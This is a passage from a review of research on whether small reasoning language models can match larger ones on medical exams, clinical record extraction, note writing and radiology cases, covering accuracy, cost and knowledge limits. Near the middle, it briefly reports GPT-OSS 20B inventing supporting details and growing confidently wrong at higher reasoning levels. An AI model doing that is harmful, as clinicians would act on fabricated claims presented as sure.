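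Every model scored highest with step-by-step reasoning or a reasoning budget of 128 to 256 tokens, and scored 7 to 13 points below its best at 1,024 tokens. The researchers call this overthinking, and they counted how often a model switched from a correct first answer to a wrong one as it kept reasoning. MedGemma 4B did so in 13.2% of cases when it had the abstract. That would lower its score by about ten points, close to the 11.4 it lost between the smallest and largest budgets. For comparison, they report a rate of 1.8% for MedGemma 27B on MIRAGE without supporting text, but the models differ in size, so the two rates can't show that the abstract caused the difference.

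The instruction to look for missed diagnoses may have caused some of these changes in the model's answers. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula point out that the same instruction improved answers when the model had no abstract, so the wording can't be the whole cause. They did not test a different wording.

Voting avoided most of the harm from step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning cut MedGemma 4B's score from 73.1% to 56.2%, and a vote among five attempts brought it back to 74.3%, which suggests that the model's errors varied between attempts. Agreement among the attempts also helps identify correct answers. On four-option questions, all five attempts agreed in 15.3% of cases where the majority was right and 0.7% of cases where it was wrong. If half of all majority answers are right, a unanimous vote is correct about 96% of the time, but only 8% of questions produce one. The hospital could send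 questions with split votes to a physician, but that would be most of the questions.

### Equivalency points and the equations behind them

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula list six pairs of settings that they regard as equally accurate, but the pairs are limited evidence that a small model can match a large one. All the pairs that compare a small model with a 27B model depend on a supplied abstract, and the two pairs without supporting text each compare models of the same size. One of the pairs that uses an abstract doesn't meet the researchers' own standard, because Gemma-3 4B scored 70.1% and MedGemma 27B scored 77.4%. In another, Gemma-3 1B scored 67.3% and Gemma-3 27B scored 60.0%, but only because the larger model answered directly. It scored 72.2% with 256 tokens of reasoning.

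They summarize their results in an equation for accuracy:

A = A_base(S) + Δ_F + Δ_P + Δ_C − Ω

Here A_base(S) is the accuracy of a general model with S billion parameters answering directly, and the next three terms are the gains from medical training, from the way of prompting, and from supplied text. Ω is the loss from overthinking. On MIRAGE the first term is

A_base(S) = 34.9 + 14.4 × log₁₀ S

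so making a model ten times larger adds 14.4 points. (Their paper gives the constant as 21.6, but that would predict a score of 21.6% for the 1B model, which got 34.6%. Fitting the three scores again gives 34.9.) The gain from a forced budget of b tokens is

Δ_P = Δ_max × (1 − e^(−b/τ))

where Δ_max is the most that reasoning can add and τ sets how quickly the gain levels off. For Gemma-3 1B, Δ_max is 12.0 points and τ is 500 tokens. For Gemma-3 4B, they are 7.0 points and 250 tokens.

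The equation limits how far reasoning can make up for a smaller model. To match the 4B model's direct answers, the 1B model has to gain 9.5 points, the difference between 34.6% and 44.1%. Setting Δ_P to 9.5 gives a budget of about 780 tokens, and in the experiment the 1B model had passed the 4B model's score by the time its budget reached 768 tokens. To match Gemma-3 27B's direct answers, the 4B model has to gain 11.2 points. Since reasoning can add at most 7.0 points, no budget is large enough.

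Supplied text adds roughly 25 points, and the researchers estimate that it removes 60% to 80% of the value of longer reasoning. Ω, the predicted loss from reasoning too long, then grows with every token beyond the best budget. For Gemma-3 4B, it is 1.3 points per 100 tokens beyond 128, or 11.6 points at a budget of 1,024. The measured loss at that budget was 10.7 points.

As Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula acknowledge, these equations describe the data and don't predict how other models will behave. Even within the data, they can be far off. For MedGemma 27B with a 128-token budget, the formula gives 66.6%, but the model scored 58.1%.

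### What thinking costs

The cost equation adds the price of the tokens to the cost of searching for documents and of medical training:

C = p(S) × T + C_search + C_training

The price p(S) is $0.03 per million tokens for a 4B model and $0.10 for a 27B model. A step-by-step answer uses T = 300 tokens, and an answer with a forced budget of b uses 300 + 1.5b tokens. Searching costs $100 per million questions, and medical training costs $1,300 per million if the hospital asks 20 million questions a year.

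Gemma-3 4B with a 128-token budget and a supplied abstract uses 492 tokens per question, so a million questions cost $14.76 in tokens and $100 in searching, or about $115. With MedGemma 27B reasoning step by step, they cost $30 in tokens, $100 in searching and $1,300 in training, or $1,430. The researchers' finding that the small model is about as accurate at 8% of the cost comes from these totals. Nearly all of the saving is the charge for medical training, which assumes that the hospital collects the data and trains the model itself. But Google has already trained MedGemma and lets anyone download it. Without the training charge, the 27B model costs $130 and the small model saves 12%.

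The difference in speed is larger. The researchers estimate that the small model answers in 2.8 seconds and the 27B model in 8.9. Extra reasoning also slows the 27B model when it has no supplied text. MedGemma 27B takes about 52 seconds to reach 80.1% with a 1,024-token budget, while a vote of five parallel attempts takes nine seconds and scores 76.9%.

Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded what twelve models actually cost on commercial servers in their multiple-choice test. The table shows seven of them.

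| Model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens (millions) | Cost of the run | Cost per 1,000 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2 | 5.2 | $0.16 | $0.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.0 | 5.8 | $0.48 | $0.20 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 82.9 | 17.6 | $2.78 | $1.09 |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7 | 5.0 | $20.03 | $7.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.8 | 6.0 | $0.84 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.8 | 5.8 | $7.60 | $2.85 |
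| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 88.3 | 8.1 | $5.92 | $2.18 |

Qwen 3.5 9B cost more than three times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284B parameters, and scored four points lower. The two cost about the same per million tokens (16 and 14 cents), so almost all of the difference in cost comes from the 9B model's longer reasoning. On rented servers, a small model that reasons at length can lose its price advantage over a much larger one.

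These prices are a poor guide to the cost of running a model in-house. A provider spreads the cost of its machines over many customers and charges what they will pay. MedGemma 27B, which came from a different provider than most of the other models, cost about $4 per million tokens, around forty times the price that Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula use for 27B models of the same architecture. A hospital pays for its hardware whether or not anyone is using it, so extra tokens mostly use up time and capacity.

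The computer has to read every active parameter from memory for each token it writes, so multiplying active parameters by tokens gives a rough measure of how long an answer takes. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question and MedGemma 27B about 1,600, so the 9B model would take nearly 20% longer on the same machine, despite being a third of the size. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula estimate that a 27B model writes 35 tokens a second on one data-center card. At that speed MedGemma 27B would take about 46 seconds per question, and Qwen 3.5 9B would take about 55 seconds on the same card. The 9B model would still need only a third of the memory. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 13B active parameters and about 1,950 tokens per question, would take half as long as Qwen 3.5 9B, but few hospitals have the memory to hold it. GPT-OSS 20B would be much the fastest of the four, though it is also the least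 accurate.

Combining several small models doesn't avoid the problem. When the six smaller models in the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal voted on each question, they got 85.1% right, less than the 86.8% that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored alone.

### Finding information in patient records

Much of the work a hospital might give a model is extracting facts from text. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, reasoning training did little to improve performance on such work. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. It tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks included classifying diseases, extracting drug names and answering questions about a note. Each model did every task twice, once asked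 for only the answer and once to reason step by step first.

The step-by-step prompt lowered the scores of 82 of the 95 models. Weaker models lost more on average, and longer reasoning went with larger losses, even when the researchers compared each model's two answers to the same questions. Models answered wrongly more often when their reasoning was full of numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" for platelet count. A clinical expert who reviewed some of the reasoning found cases in which a model had mistaken a past condition for a current one.

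The same study also contains evidence that reasoning helps, from tests of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with their built-in thinking on and off. The table gives average scores out of 100 across all 87 tasks. The first two score columns come from the prompt that asked only for the answer.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking on, with step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 33.3 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
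| Qwen3 8B | 33.9 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.8 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

Thinking raised the score at every size, and the 4B and 8B models gained the most. With thinking on in both, the 8B model came within two points of the 235B model, and it beat the 235B model when the larger model's thinking was off. Asking a model to write out its reasoning as well lowered the score. Wu and colleagues discuss the harm from step-by-step prompts but not the comparison between the 8B and 235B models, which is more useful to a hospital choosing a small model. Size can still matter for these tasks, since GPT-OSS 120B scored about eight points higher than GPT-OSS 20B.

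Reasoning may offer no benefit on simpler labelling tasks. In a 2026 conference talk covered by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Dharmam Savani reported that reasoning models labelled chest X-ray reports no more accurately than standard models and used far more energy. AuntMinnie's summary of the finding (*SIIM*, 2026) gives no accuracy figures.

Using a larger model can also fail to help. Domingo-Aldama, Merino Prado and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging electronic health records for atrial fibrillation cohort generation*, used Spanish discharge reports from the Basque public health service. For each patient, the model had to decide whether atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, had returned or persisted between one month and two years after it first appeared, answering yes, no or unknown. The team presented the reports in three main ways: all at once, through a summary that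 the model updated report by report, and one report at a time with the date of the first episode supplied. These are the percentages of the 108 test patients that each model classified correctly.

| Model | All reports at once | Running summary | One report at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 59 | 48 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 34 | 59 | 79 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 41 | 69 | 74 |
| MedGemma 27B | 28 | 63 | 70 |

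Gemma-3 12B had the best score of any language model, five points above Gemma-3 27B. That gap is about five patients, too few to show that the smaller model is better, but the larger one had no clear advantage once the team had broken the task into short questions. When a model had to condense the whole history itself, Gemma-3 27B led by ten points. When given all the reports at once, most models did about as well as one that always answered "unknown", which would get 39%.

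MedGemma 27B also lost some points because the team asked for a label alone and the model sometimes added an explanation, which counted as an error. This happened with five patients in its best set-up, and getting all five right would only have tied it with Gemma-3 27B. None of the models beat the team's own program of hand-written text patterns, which got 82% right, although the language models took far less work to set up. Training the 12B model on this task lowered its score to 69%.

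### Writing clinical notes

A clinical note written from a conversation must be complete without adding anything the patient and doctor didn't say. In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) tested whether reasoning helps models write SOAP notes, which record what the patient reports, what the clinician observes, the assessment and the plan. Three models wrote notes for 326 conversations, with their built-in reasoning on and off. Each note received a similarity score from 0 to 1, averaged over seven automatic comparisons with a reference note, and a grade from 1 to 5 from another language model, GPT-5.4 mini.

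| Model | Similarity, reasoning off | Similarity, reasoning on | Grade, reasoning off | Grade, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 | 0.454 | 4.10 | 3.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.506 | 0.500 | 3.99 | 3.97 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.498 | 0.494 | 3.95 | 3.93 |

With reasoning off, Google's small Gemma 4 E4B came close to GPT-5.4 on both measures. Turning reasoning on made almost no difference to Gemma but clearly hurt GPT-5.4, which then scored below Gemma. Showing Gemma one similar conversation and its finished note helped more than reasoning, raising its similarity score from 0.498 to 0.517, level with GPT-5.4 without an example.

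How much GPT-5.4 lost with reasoning on depends on how the scores are averaged. Faisal gave equal weight to three sets of conversations, and GPT-5.4's grade fell most, from 4.10 to 2.50, on a set of only ten. If every conversation counts equally, its average grade falls by about 0.4 instead of 0.8. The uncertainty around its similarity score was also several times larger with reasoning on, which suggests that reasoning made some notes much worse and left others nearly unchanged. No clinician graded the notes, and similarity measures penalize a good note that uses different words from the reference.

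*Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (2026) reports a study at a Swiss hospital in which physicians graded German discharge notes for internal medicine patients without knowing which of three open models had written them. Mixtral 8×7B, the smallest of the three and the only one trained on the task, did best overall, ahead of Mixtral 8×22B and Llama 3.1 70B. The physicians often disagreed about a note's quality, so small differences between models mean little. All three models got better grades on simple cases than on complicated ones.

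## Whether small models lack facts or inference

A small model can get a medical question wrong because it never learned a fact the answer depends on, or because it has the facts and draws the wrong conclusion from them. Reasoning training should reduce errors of inference but not supply missing facts. The claim that reasoning can replace size therefore requires evidence that small models' errors are mostly errors of inference.

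A simple formula shows how much depends on the mix:

Accuracy = K × R + (1 − K) × g

K is the chance that the model has stored every fact a question needs, R is the chance that it then reasons correctly, and g is the chance of guessing right when a fact is missing. With four answer choices, g is 0.25, and without answer choices it is close to zero. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical models with made-up values of K and R.

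| Imaginary model | K | R | Accuracy with four options (%) | Accuracy with options withheld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small general | 0.60 | 0.75 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| Small reasoning | 0.60 | 0.95 | 67.0 | 57.0 |
| Large general | 0.85 | 0.75 | 67.5 | 63.8 |
| Large reasoning | 0.85 | 0.95 | 84.5 | 80.8 |

With four options, the small reasoning model scores almost the same as the large general one, and a researcher might report a crossover. Without the options, the small model falls almost seven points behind, because it had been guessing more often. The gap between the real models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested also widened without the options.

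Better inference helps only on questions whose facts the model has, so reasoning training adds 12 points to the small model and 17 to the large one. This would explain why m1 and HuatuoGPT-o1 gained more at larger sizes. Even with perfect inference, the small model would reach only 70%.

The formula treats K as fixed, as if reasoning had no effect on which facts a model can use. That is only partly true.

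### How many facts a small model can hold

The usual estimate of two bits of knowledge per parameter comes from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on made-up biographies and measured how much they retained. The figure held when they stored each parameter in only eight bits. By their estimate, a 7B model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all textbooks combined.

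In theory, then, a 9B model has enough capacity to store everything a medical exam asks. Whether it has stored a particular fact also depends on how often that fact appeared in training. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, but only one bit when each appeared 100 times. A common disease probably appears often enough in a model's training text, but a disorder known from a few dozen case reports may not.

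*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that a model's capacity to memorize facts grows in proportion to its size. It concluded that models of ordinary size can't memorize all public facts and need an outside source for some of them.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies underestimated how much a transformer can store because the models were trained too briefly and tuned too little. They searched for the smallest one-layer network that could memorize a set of random facts perfectly, showing it each fact up to 40,000 times. For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider network could hold many more.

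This result does not yet help the hospital. The parameter count leaves out the table that stores a list of numbers for each person, place or relation. In these experiments that table grew with the number of facts, so the total number of parameters grew too. Also, few facts appear 40,000 times in real training text.

Developers' published scores support Li's view that skills, unlike facts, compress into small models. Open models of a given size improved by about two points a month on GPQA's science questions, which need a lot of reasoning. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, they improved by 0.03 points a month, although only ten models had published scores. In the formula, R rises quickly with each new generation of small models, while K rises very little. Some of the GPQA gain may come from developers tuning their models to a well-known test.

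Model size matters most for facts of intermediate obscurity. Li sorted questions into seven grades of obscurity and found that making a model ten times larger added about 7 points on the easiest grade, 30 on the fourth and 2 on the hardest. Even small models get the most familiar facts right, and hardly any open model gets the most obscure ones right. If medical facts follow the same pattern, a hospital that chose a small model would lose the most accuracy on conditions that are uncommon but well described.

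### Recalling a fact the model has stored

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it given the preceding passage, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it without the passage.

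In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1B model had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27B model. The strongest closed models had stored 95% to 98%, but without thinking they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they had not stored. K is therefore the probability that the model stored a fact multiplied by the probability that it can recall a stored fact, and reasoning raises the second probability.

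Thinking seems to aid recall partly through the extra computation it allows. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model still scored 26.2% on one set of factual questions, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the extra computation must have mattered even with meaningless text. The benefit increased with length up to about 2,000 tokens, then shrank.

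The content of the reasoning helps as well. Gekhman and colleagues took the related facts the model had written while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking. For example, a model that can't immediately name the enzyme missing in Gaucher disease might first write that the disease makes a fat called glucocerebroside build up in cells, which makes the word "glucocerebrosidase" more likely to come next. When one of the related facts was false, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

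Less capable models gained more from reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen3 32B, which is small enough for many hospitals to run, correctly answered nearly twice as many SimpleQA questions at least once in many attempts. A small reasoning model may therefore have more usable knowledge than its score without reasoning suggests.

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when questions followed the order of the source text, and 74% when questions reversed it. Thinking cut this nine-point gap to two. With multiple-choice options, the reverse questions were no harder than the forward ones. Diagnosis may often work like a reverse question, because textbooks go from a disease to its signs and clinicians go from the signs to the disease. If so, multiple-choice exams hide a weakness that would show up with real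 patients, and reasoning would partly correct it. This is a guess, because the facts in the study were not medical.

Models may not yet be good at recalling facts they have learned. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS 20B's scores on two sets of factual questions by 1.1 and 1.3 points, but did not improve its mathematics scores. One likely reason is that its reasoning training rewarded solving problems more than recalling facts.

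### Why longer thinking can't supply a missing fact

Thinking cannot produce information that the model doesn't contain. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove this for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nothing else in the model's training would allow it to work out:

I(A; answer) ≤ I(A; reasoning) ≤ I(A; model)

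Here A is the correct answer, and I(A; X) is the information, in bits, that X carries about it. The reasoning text comes only from the question and the model, so it can't carry more information about A than the model does, and the final answer can't carry more than the reasoning. The same argument applies to voting among many attempts.

The proof also gives a minimum error rate. If there are m equally likely answers, the model is wrong at least this often:

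1 − (I(A; model) + 1) / log₂ m

If a question has 1,000 possible answers, log₂ m is about 10. However long it reasons, a model with no information about the right answer will be wrong at least 90% of the time, and a model with four bits of information will be wrong at least half the time.

Medical facts are often less arbitrary than this. A model that hasn't stored a drug's side effect may be able to work it out from how the drug acts. The proof applies best to facts such as a dose limit or the gene behind a rare syndrome.

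Zhao and colleagues also tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to outside sources. Most did not become consistently more accurate with more thinking. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. The recall experiments mostly compared thinking with no thinking, so the two sets of results are compatible. Turning thinking on can help, but further increases add little.

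Longer thinking also made some models answer questions they should have declined. The researchers told most models to answer only when sure. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-OSS 20B got wrong rose by 25 percentage points between its low and high reasoning levels. The model had declined to answer 95% of these newly missed questions at the low level. In one case, it first suggested that a researcher had "maybe" received an honor in 2005, then invented supporting details and became "fairly sure" of the wrong year. A hospital that uses this model for factual questions may be better off with a lower reasoning level, because a clinician can act more safely on "I don't know" than on a confident error.

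### Sorting medical questions into knowledge and reasoning

If small models mainly lacked facts, a small reasoning model should fall behind on questions that test knowledge and keep up on those that test reasoning. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 12,609 questions from 11 medical tests into these two groups, using a small language model they had trained on questions labeled by experts. The model agreed with the experts' labels on 81% of 100 new questions, about as often as another medical expert did (79%).

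The sorting model classed 32.8% of the questions as needing complex reasoning. The share was 8.5% on MedMCQA, 65.4% on MedQA-USMLE and 97.7% on MedBullets. A rule based only on a question's word count also matched the experts 72% of the time, so the reasoning group is partly a group of long questions.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows accuracy after the researchers put a wrong answer at the start of the model's response.

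| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | All | All, wrong answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4 | 36.0 | 44.4 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on m1's examples | 60.5 | 47.1 | 56.1 | 45.3 |
| m1 7B | 58.5 | 45.5 | 54.3 | 42.5 |
| BioMed-R1 8B | 63.3 | 49.2 | 58.6 | 56.4 |
| QwQ 32B | 68.2 | 53.6 | 63.4 | 58.1 |
| BioMed-R1 32B | 68.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 | 61.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | 70.9 | 56.9 | 66.3 | 60.2 |
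| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 58.5 | 68.2 | 63.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 75.3 | 64.3 | 71.7 | 68.0 |
| o4-mini | 77.0 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 74.3 |

Every model did worse on the reasoning questions than on the knowledge questions, including the models trained to reason. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, trails the general model GPT-4o by 4.8 points on knowledge and 4.9 on reasoning. If QwQ lacked only facts, it should have kept up with GPT-4o on the reasoning questions.

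Reasoning methods also helped on the knowledge questions. A step-by-step prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 8.5 points on knowledge and 4.7 on reasoning. Thapa and colleagues added reinforcement learning on hard reasoning questions to the version trained on m1's examples, and its score rose by 3.1 points on knowledge and 1.9 on reasoning. Training on hard knowledge questions instead worked almost as well. The gains on knowledge fit the evidence that thinking helps a model recall what it has stored.

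Size also helped on the reasoning questions. HuatuoGPT-o1's 70B version scores 14.0 points higher than its 8B version on knowledge questions and 12.1 points higher on reasoning questions. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, the larger models had a bigger lead on MedBullets, which tests almost only reasoning, than on MedMCQA, which tests almost only knowledge.

Small models may do worse on reasoning questions because these need several facts at once. If a small model has each relevant fact with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it has all the facts it needs for 90% of questions that need one fact, but for only 59% of those that need five. A long patient case can therefore expose missing knowledge more than a short factual question does, so a wrong answer to it does not show that the model reasoned badly.

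One comparison does fit the view that smaller models lack facts more than inference. BioMed-R1 32B is less than half the size of HuatuoGPT-o1 70B. It scores within 0.4 points of the larger model on reasoning but 2.7 points lower on knowledge.

The researchers also ran a control that the m1 study lacked. Training Llama 3.1 8B on m1's questions and final answers alone raised its overall score from 44.4% to 47.8%, while including DeepSeek-R1's reasoning raised it to 56.1%. The reasoning text accounts for most of the gain, although it also states medical facts. Including the reasoning made little difference for two other training sets, which had shorter reasoning written by GPT-4o.

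### Planted wrong answers

A model that answers a question correctly and then gets it wrong after a misleading hint probably had the facts. Thapa and colleagues tested for this by starting each model's response with a sentence such as "I think the answer is X, but I am not sure", where X was wrong, and letting the model continue. They averaged the results over three versions of the sentence.

Llama 3.1 8B lost 15 points, and the version trained on m1's examples lost almost 11. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than four and o4-mini almost none. The 8B version of HuatuoGPT-o1 trained only by imitation dropped from 51.9% to 32.6%, while the one also trained with reinforcement learning dropped only from 52.9% to 45.2%. Reinforcement learning barely changed the model's normal score but made it much better at abandoning a wrong idea.

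To build BioMed-R1, Thapa and colleagues added wrong answers to about a quarter of m1's examples to teach the model to override them, then used reinforcement learning on 7,627 hard reasoning questions. The 8B version, built from Llama 3.1, loses only 2.2 points when a question includes a planted wrong answer. The planted sentences in training closely resembled those in the test, so some of this resistance may not carry over to conversations, where a physician would phrase a wrong diagnosis differently.

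This is good evidence that training can repair a weakness in inference in an 8B model. Training did much less to close the gap in ordinary accuracy, where BioMed-R1 8B is still almost six points behind the 32B version.

### What kinds of errors the models make

Bi and colleagues had three large language models read the reasoning behind each wrong answer in OpenMedEval and assign the error to one of four types. A type counted only if at least two of the three models agreed.

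| Error type | Reasoning models | General models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | 42.1 | 34.8 |
| Reasoning failure | 31.2 | 27.9 |
| Hallucination | 14.3 | 28.9 |
| Misread instructions | 12.4 | 8.4 |

Knowledge gaps are the most common type of error in both reasoning and general models, and they make up a larger share of the reasoning models' errors, as one would expect if reasoning training fixed other errors but did not supply missing facts. But this difference depends on how the judges separated knowledge gaps from hallucinations (plausible but false claims), and a model often invents a fact because it lacks the real one. Together, the two types make up 56.4% of errors for reasoning models and 63.7% for general models, so the general models have the larger combined share.

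The percentages are also shares of different error totals. The DeepSeek-R1 family averaged 68.9% on the whole test and the Qwen2.5 family 42.1%. If the shares in the table hold for these two families, knowledge gaps caused errors on about 13% of all questions for the reasoning family and 20% for the general one. Reasoning models would then have fewer knowledge gaps as well, perhaps because thinking helped them recall more.

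The judges are a weak point. One of them, Qwen3-235B, had done poorly on the Chinese exams that make up nearly all of the test. Two clinically trained authors checked 100 classifications and agreed with 87. Bi and colleagues call the results exploratory and use them only to compare the two kinds of model.

### Looking facts up

A hospital can also raise K by giving a small model a search tool. If the search supplied half of the facts that each reasoning model in the first table lacks, the small model's score on four-option questions would rise from 67.0% to 81.0% and the large model's from 84.5% to 89.8%, halving the gap. If it supplied every missing fact, both would score 95%. Gemma-3 4B's results with the right abstract in its prompt are consistent with this.

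Thapa and colleagues tested retrieval on Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, a program retrieved the two most similar questions from a set of training examples and added them to the prompt with their reasoning and answers. The best of three sets of training examples raised the model's overall score from 44.4% to 52.8%, only slightly above the 51.6% it reached with a step-by-step prompt and no retrieval. Retrieving m1's examples gave a score of 51.7%, whereas the model scored 56.1% after training on them.

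Worked examples are a less reliable source of missing facts than a reference book, because they show how to answer a similar question and may not contain the fact needed. They raised scores about as much on reasoning questions (7.5 points) as on knowledge questions (8.9), which suggests that they helped with method as well as facts. Searching guidelines or drug references might help more with knowledge, but this experiment does not show how much.

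Search also makes longer thinking more useful. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini questions whose answers are hard to find, with and without a search tool. With the tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, using nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than ten percentage points. The questions were not medical, but a small medical model without search should face the same limit.

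Search can't replace all stored knowledge, because the model has to know what to look for. A model that doesn't connect a young patient's tremor and liver disease with Wilson disease is unlikely to look up the copper tests that would confirm it.

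## Whether the crossover holds on full patient cases

Exam questions are short and designed to have one clearly best answer. A real patient's case is longer, includes findings that turn out not to matter, and may fit several diagnoses. A small reasoning model that matches a large one on MedQA-USMLE could therefore fall behind on patient cases. The simplest way to check is to test both models on full-information cases.

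### Radiology cases with a list of diagnoses

Munim and colleagues at the University Health Network in Toronto ran the test closest to the choice the hospital faces. They compared models that fit on local hardware with frontier models on 207 radiology cases from Eurorad, the European Society of Radiology's case library. Each model answered each case three times, choosing from a list of diagnoses, and its majority answer counted. Eurorad published all the cases in 2025. The team says every model's training data ended before then, which would rule out memorized answers, but the cutoffs are hard to confirm for models released in 2026, such as Qwen 3.5 9B.

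| Model | Parameters | Cases correct | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9B | 158 | 76.3 | 70.1–81.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 27B | 166 | 80.2 | 74.2–85.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21B | 167 | 80.7 | 74.8–85.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 169 | 81.6 | 75.8–86.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117B | 172 | 83.1 | 77.4–87.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 35B | 174 | 84.1 | 78.5–88.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | not published | 175 | 84.5 | 79.0–88.8 |
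| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 179 | 86.5 | 81.1–90.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | not published | 185 | 89.4 | 84.4–92.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not published | 190 | 91.8 | 87.2–94.8 |

Small models catch up with DeepSeek-R1 here. GPT-OSS 20B got only two fewer cases right than R1, which has 32 times as many parameters, and Gemma 4 31B got ten more than R1. The newest frontier models are harder to match. Qwen 3.5 9B made 49 errors, almost three times as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemma 4 31B got six fewer cases right than GPT-5.1 and eleven fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The intervals are about ten points wide, so the test can't show whether Gemma 4 31B is really worse than GPT-5.1.

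Within the Qwen 3.5 family, accuracy rose with the total number of parameters, even though the 35B model uses only 3B of them for each token. The team estimates that, at four bits per parameter, Gemma 4 31B needs about 18 GB of memory, Qwen 3.5 9B about 5 GB and R1 about 386 GB. It ran the untrained models on commercial servers, so the scores may not reflect the accuracy lost by compressing them to four bits.

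The gap also varied by specialty. Qwen 3.5 9B got 42 of the 47 musculoskeletal cases right, one more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen got 19 of the 30 pediatric cases right, and Gemini got 28.

Most errors were reasonable, in that 87% of wrong answers across all the models were other diagnoses from the list. Only Qwen 3.5 9B and 27B gave answers that were off the list, unrelated to the case or invented, and each did so seven times. However, the models were given the list, which removed part of the diagnostic work, because a radiologist would have to think of the candidates first.

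### Fine-tuning on earlier cases

Munim and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on 1,895 older Eurorad cases. GPT-OSS 120B wrote the reasoning used to train the 20B model, drawing on the radiologists' published discussions of the cases, and Qwen 3.5 122B wrote the reasoning for the 35B model. Accuracy rose from 80.7% to 86.5% for the 20B model (12 more correct cases) and from 84.1% to 87.9% for the 35B model (eight more). The 35B model was then within 1.5 percentage points of GPT-5.1.

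The 20B model's gain reflects more than training, because the fine-tuned version took a majority vote over 13 reasoning paths for each case, while the original version had three attempts. The team chose 13 because it scored best on a validation set, but doesn't describe that set. All 1,895 older cases went into training and the other 207 made up the test, so the choice of 13 may have favored the test cases. The fine-tuned 35B model used no special voting, so its smaller gain is better evidence of what training adds.

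The training seems to have worked mainly by adding knowledge. The fine-tuned 35B model solved 13 cases that the original version had missed, but missed a few that the original had solved. Two of the 13 were rare musculoskeletal conditions that no other model got right, and the training set included an earlier case of the same bone cancer and cases of related tendon infections. Munim and colleagues conclude that the model benefited more from seeing similar rare cases than from better reasoning. They did not test it on rare diseases absent from its training set. A hospital with a large archive could try the same approach, but its routine reports would rarely include the expert discussion that Eurorad publishes with each case.

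### Cases without a list of diagnoses

In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the list of answer options. They started with 98,994 open-access case reports and used OpenAI's o4-mini to split suitable ones into the patient's presentation, the clinicians' reasons and the final diagnosis. After filtering, 14,489 cases remained, of which 897 formed the test set. Four physicians reviewed 100 of the cases and judged that in 92% the diagnosis was faithful to the article and could reasonably be inferred from the presentation.

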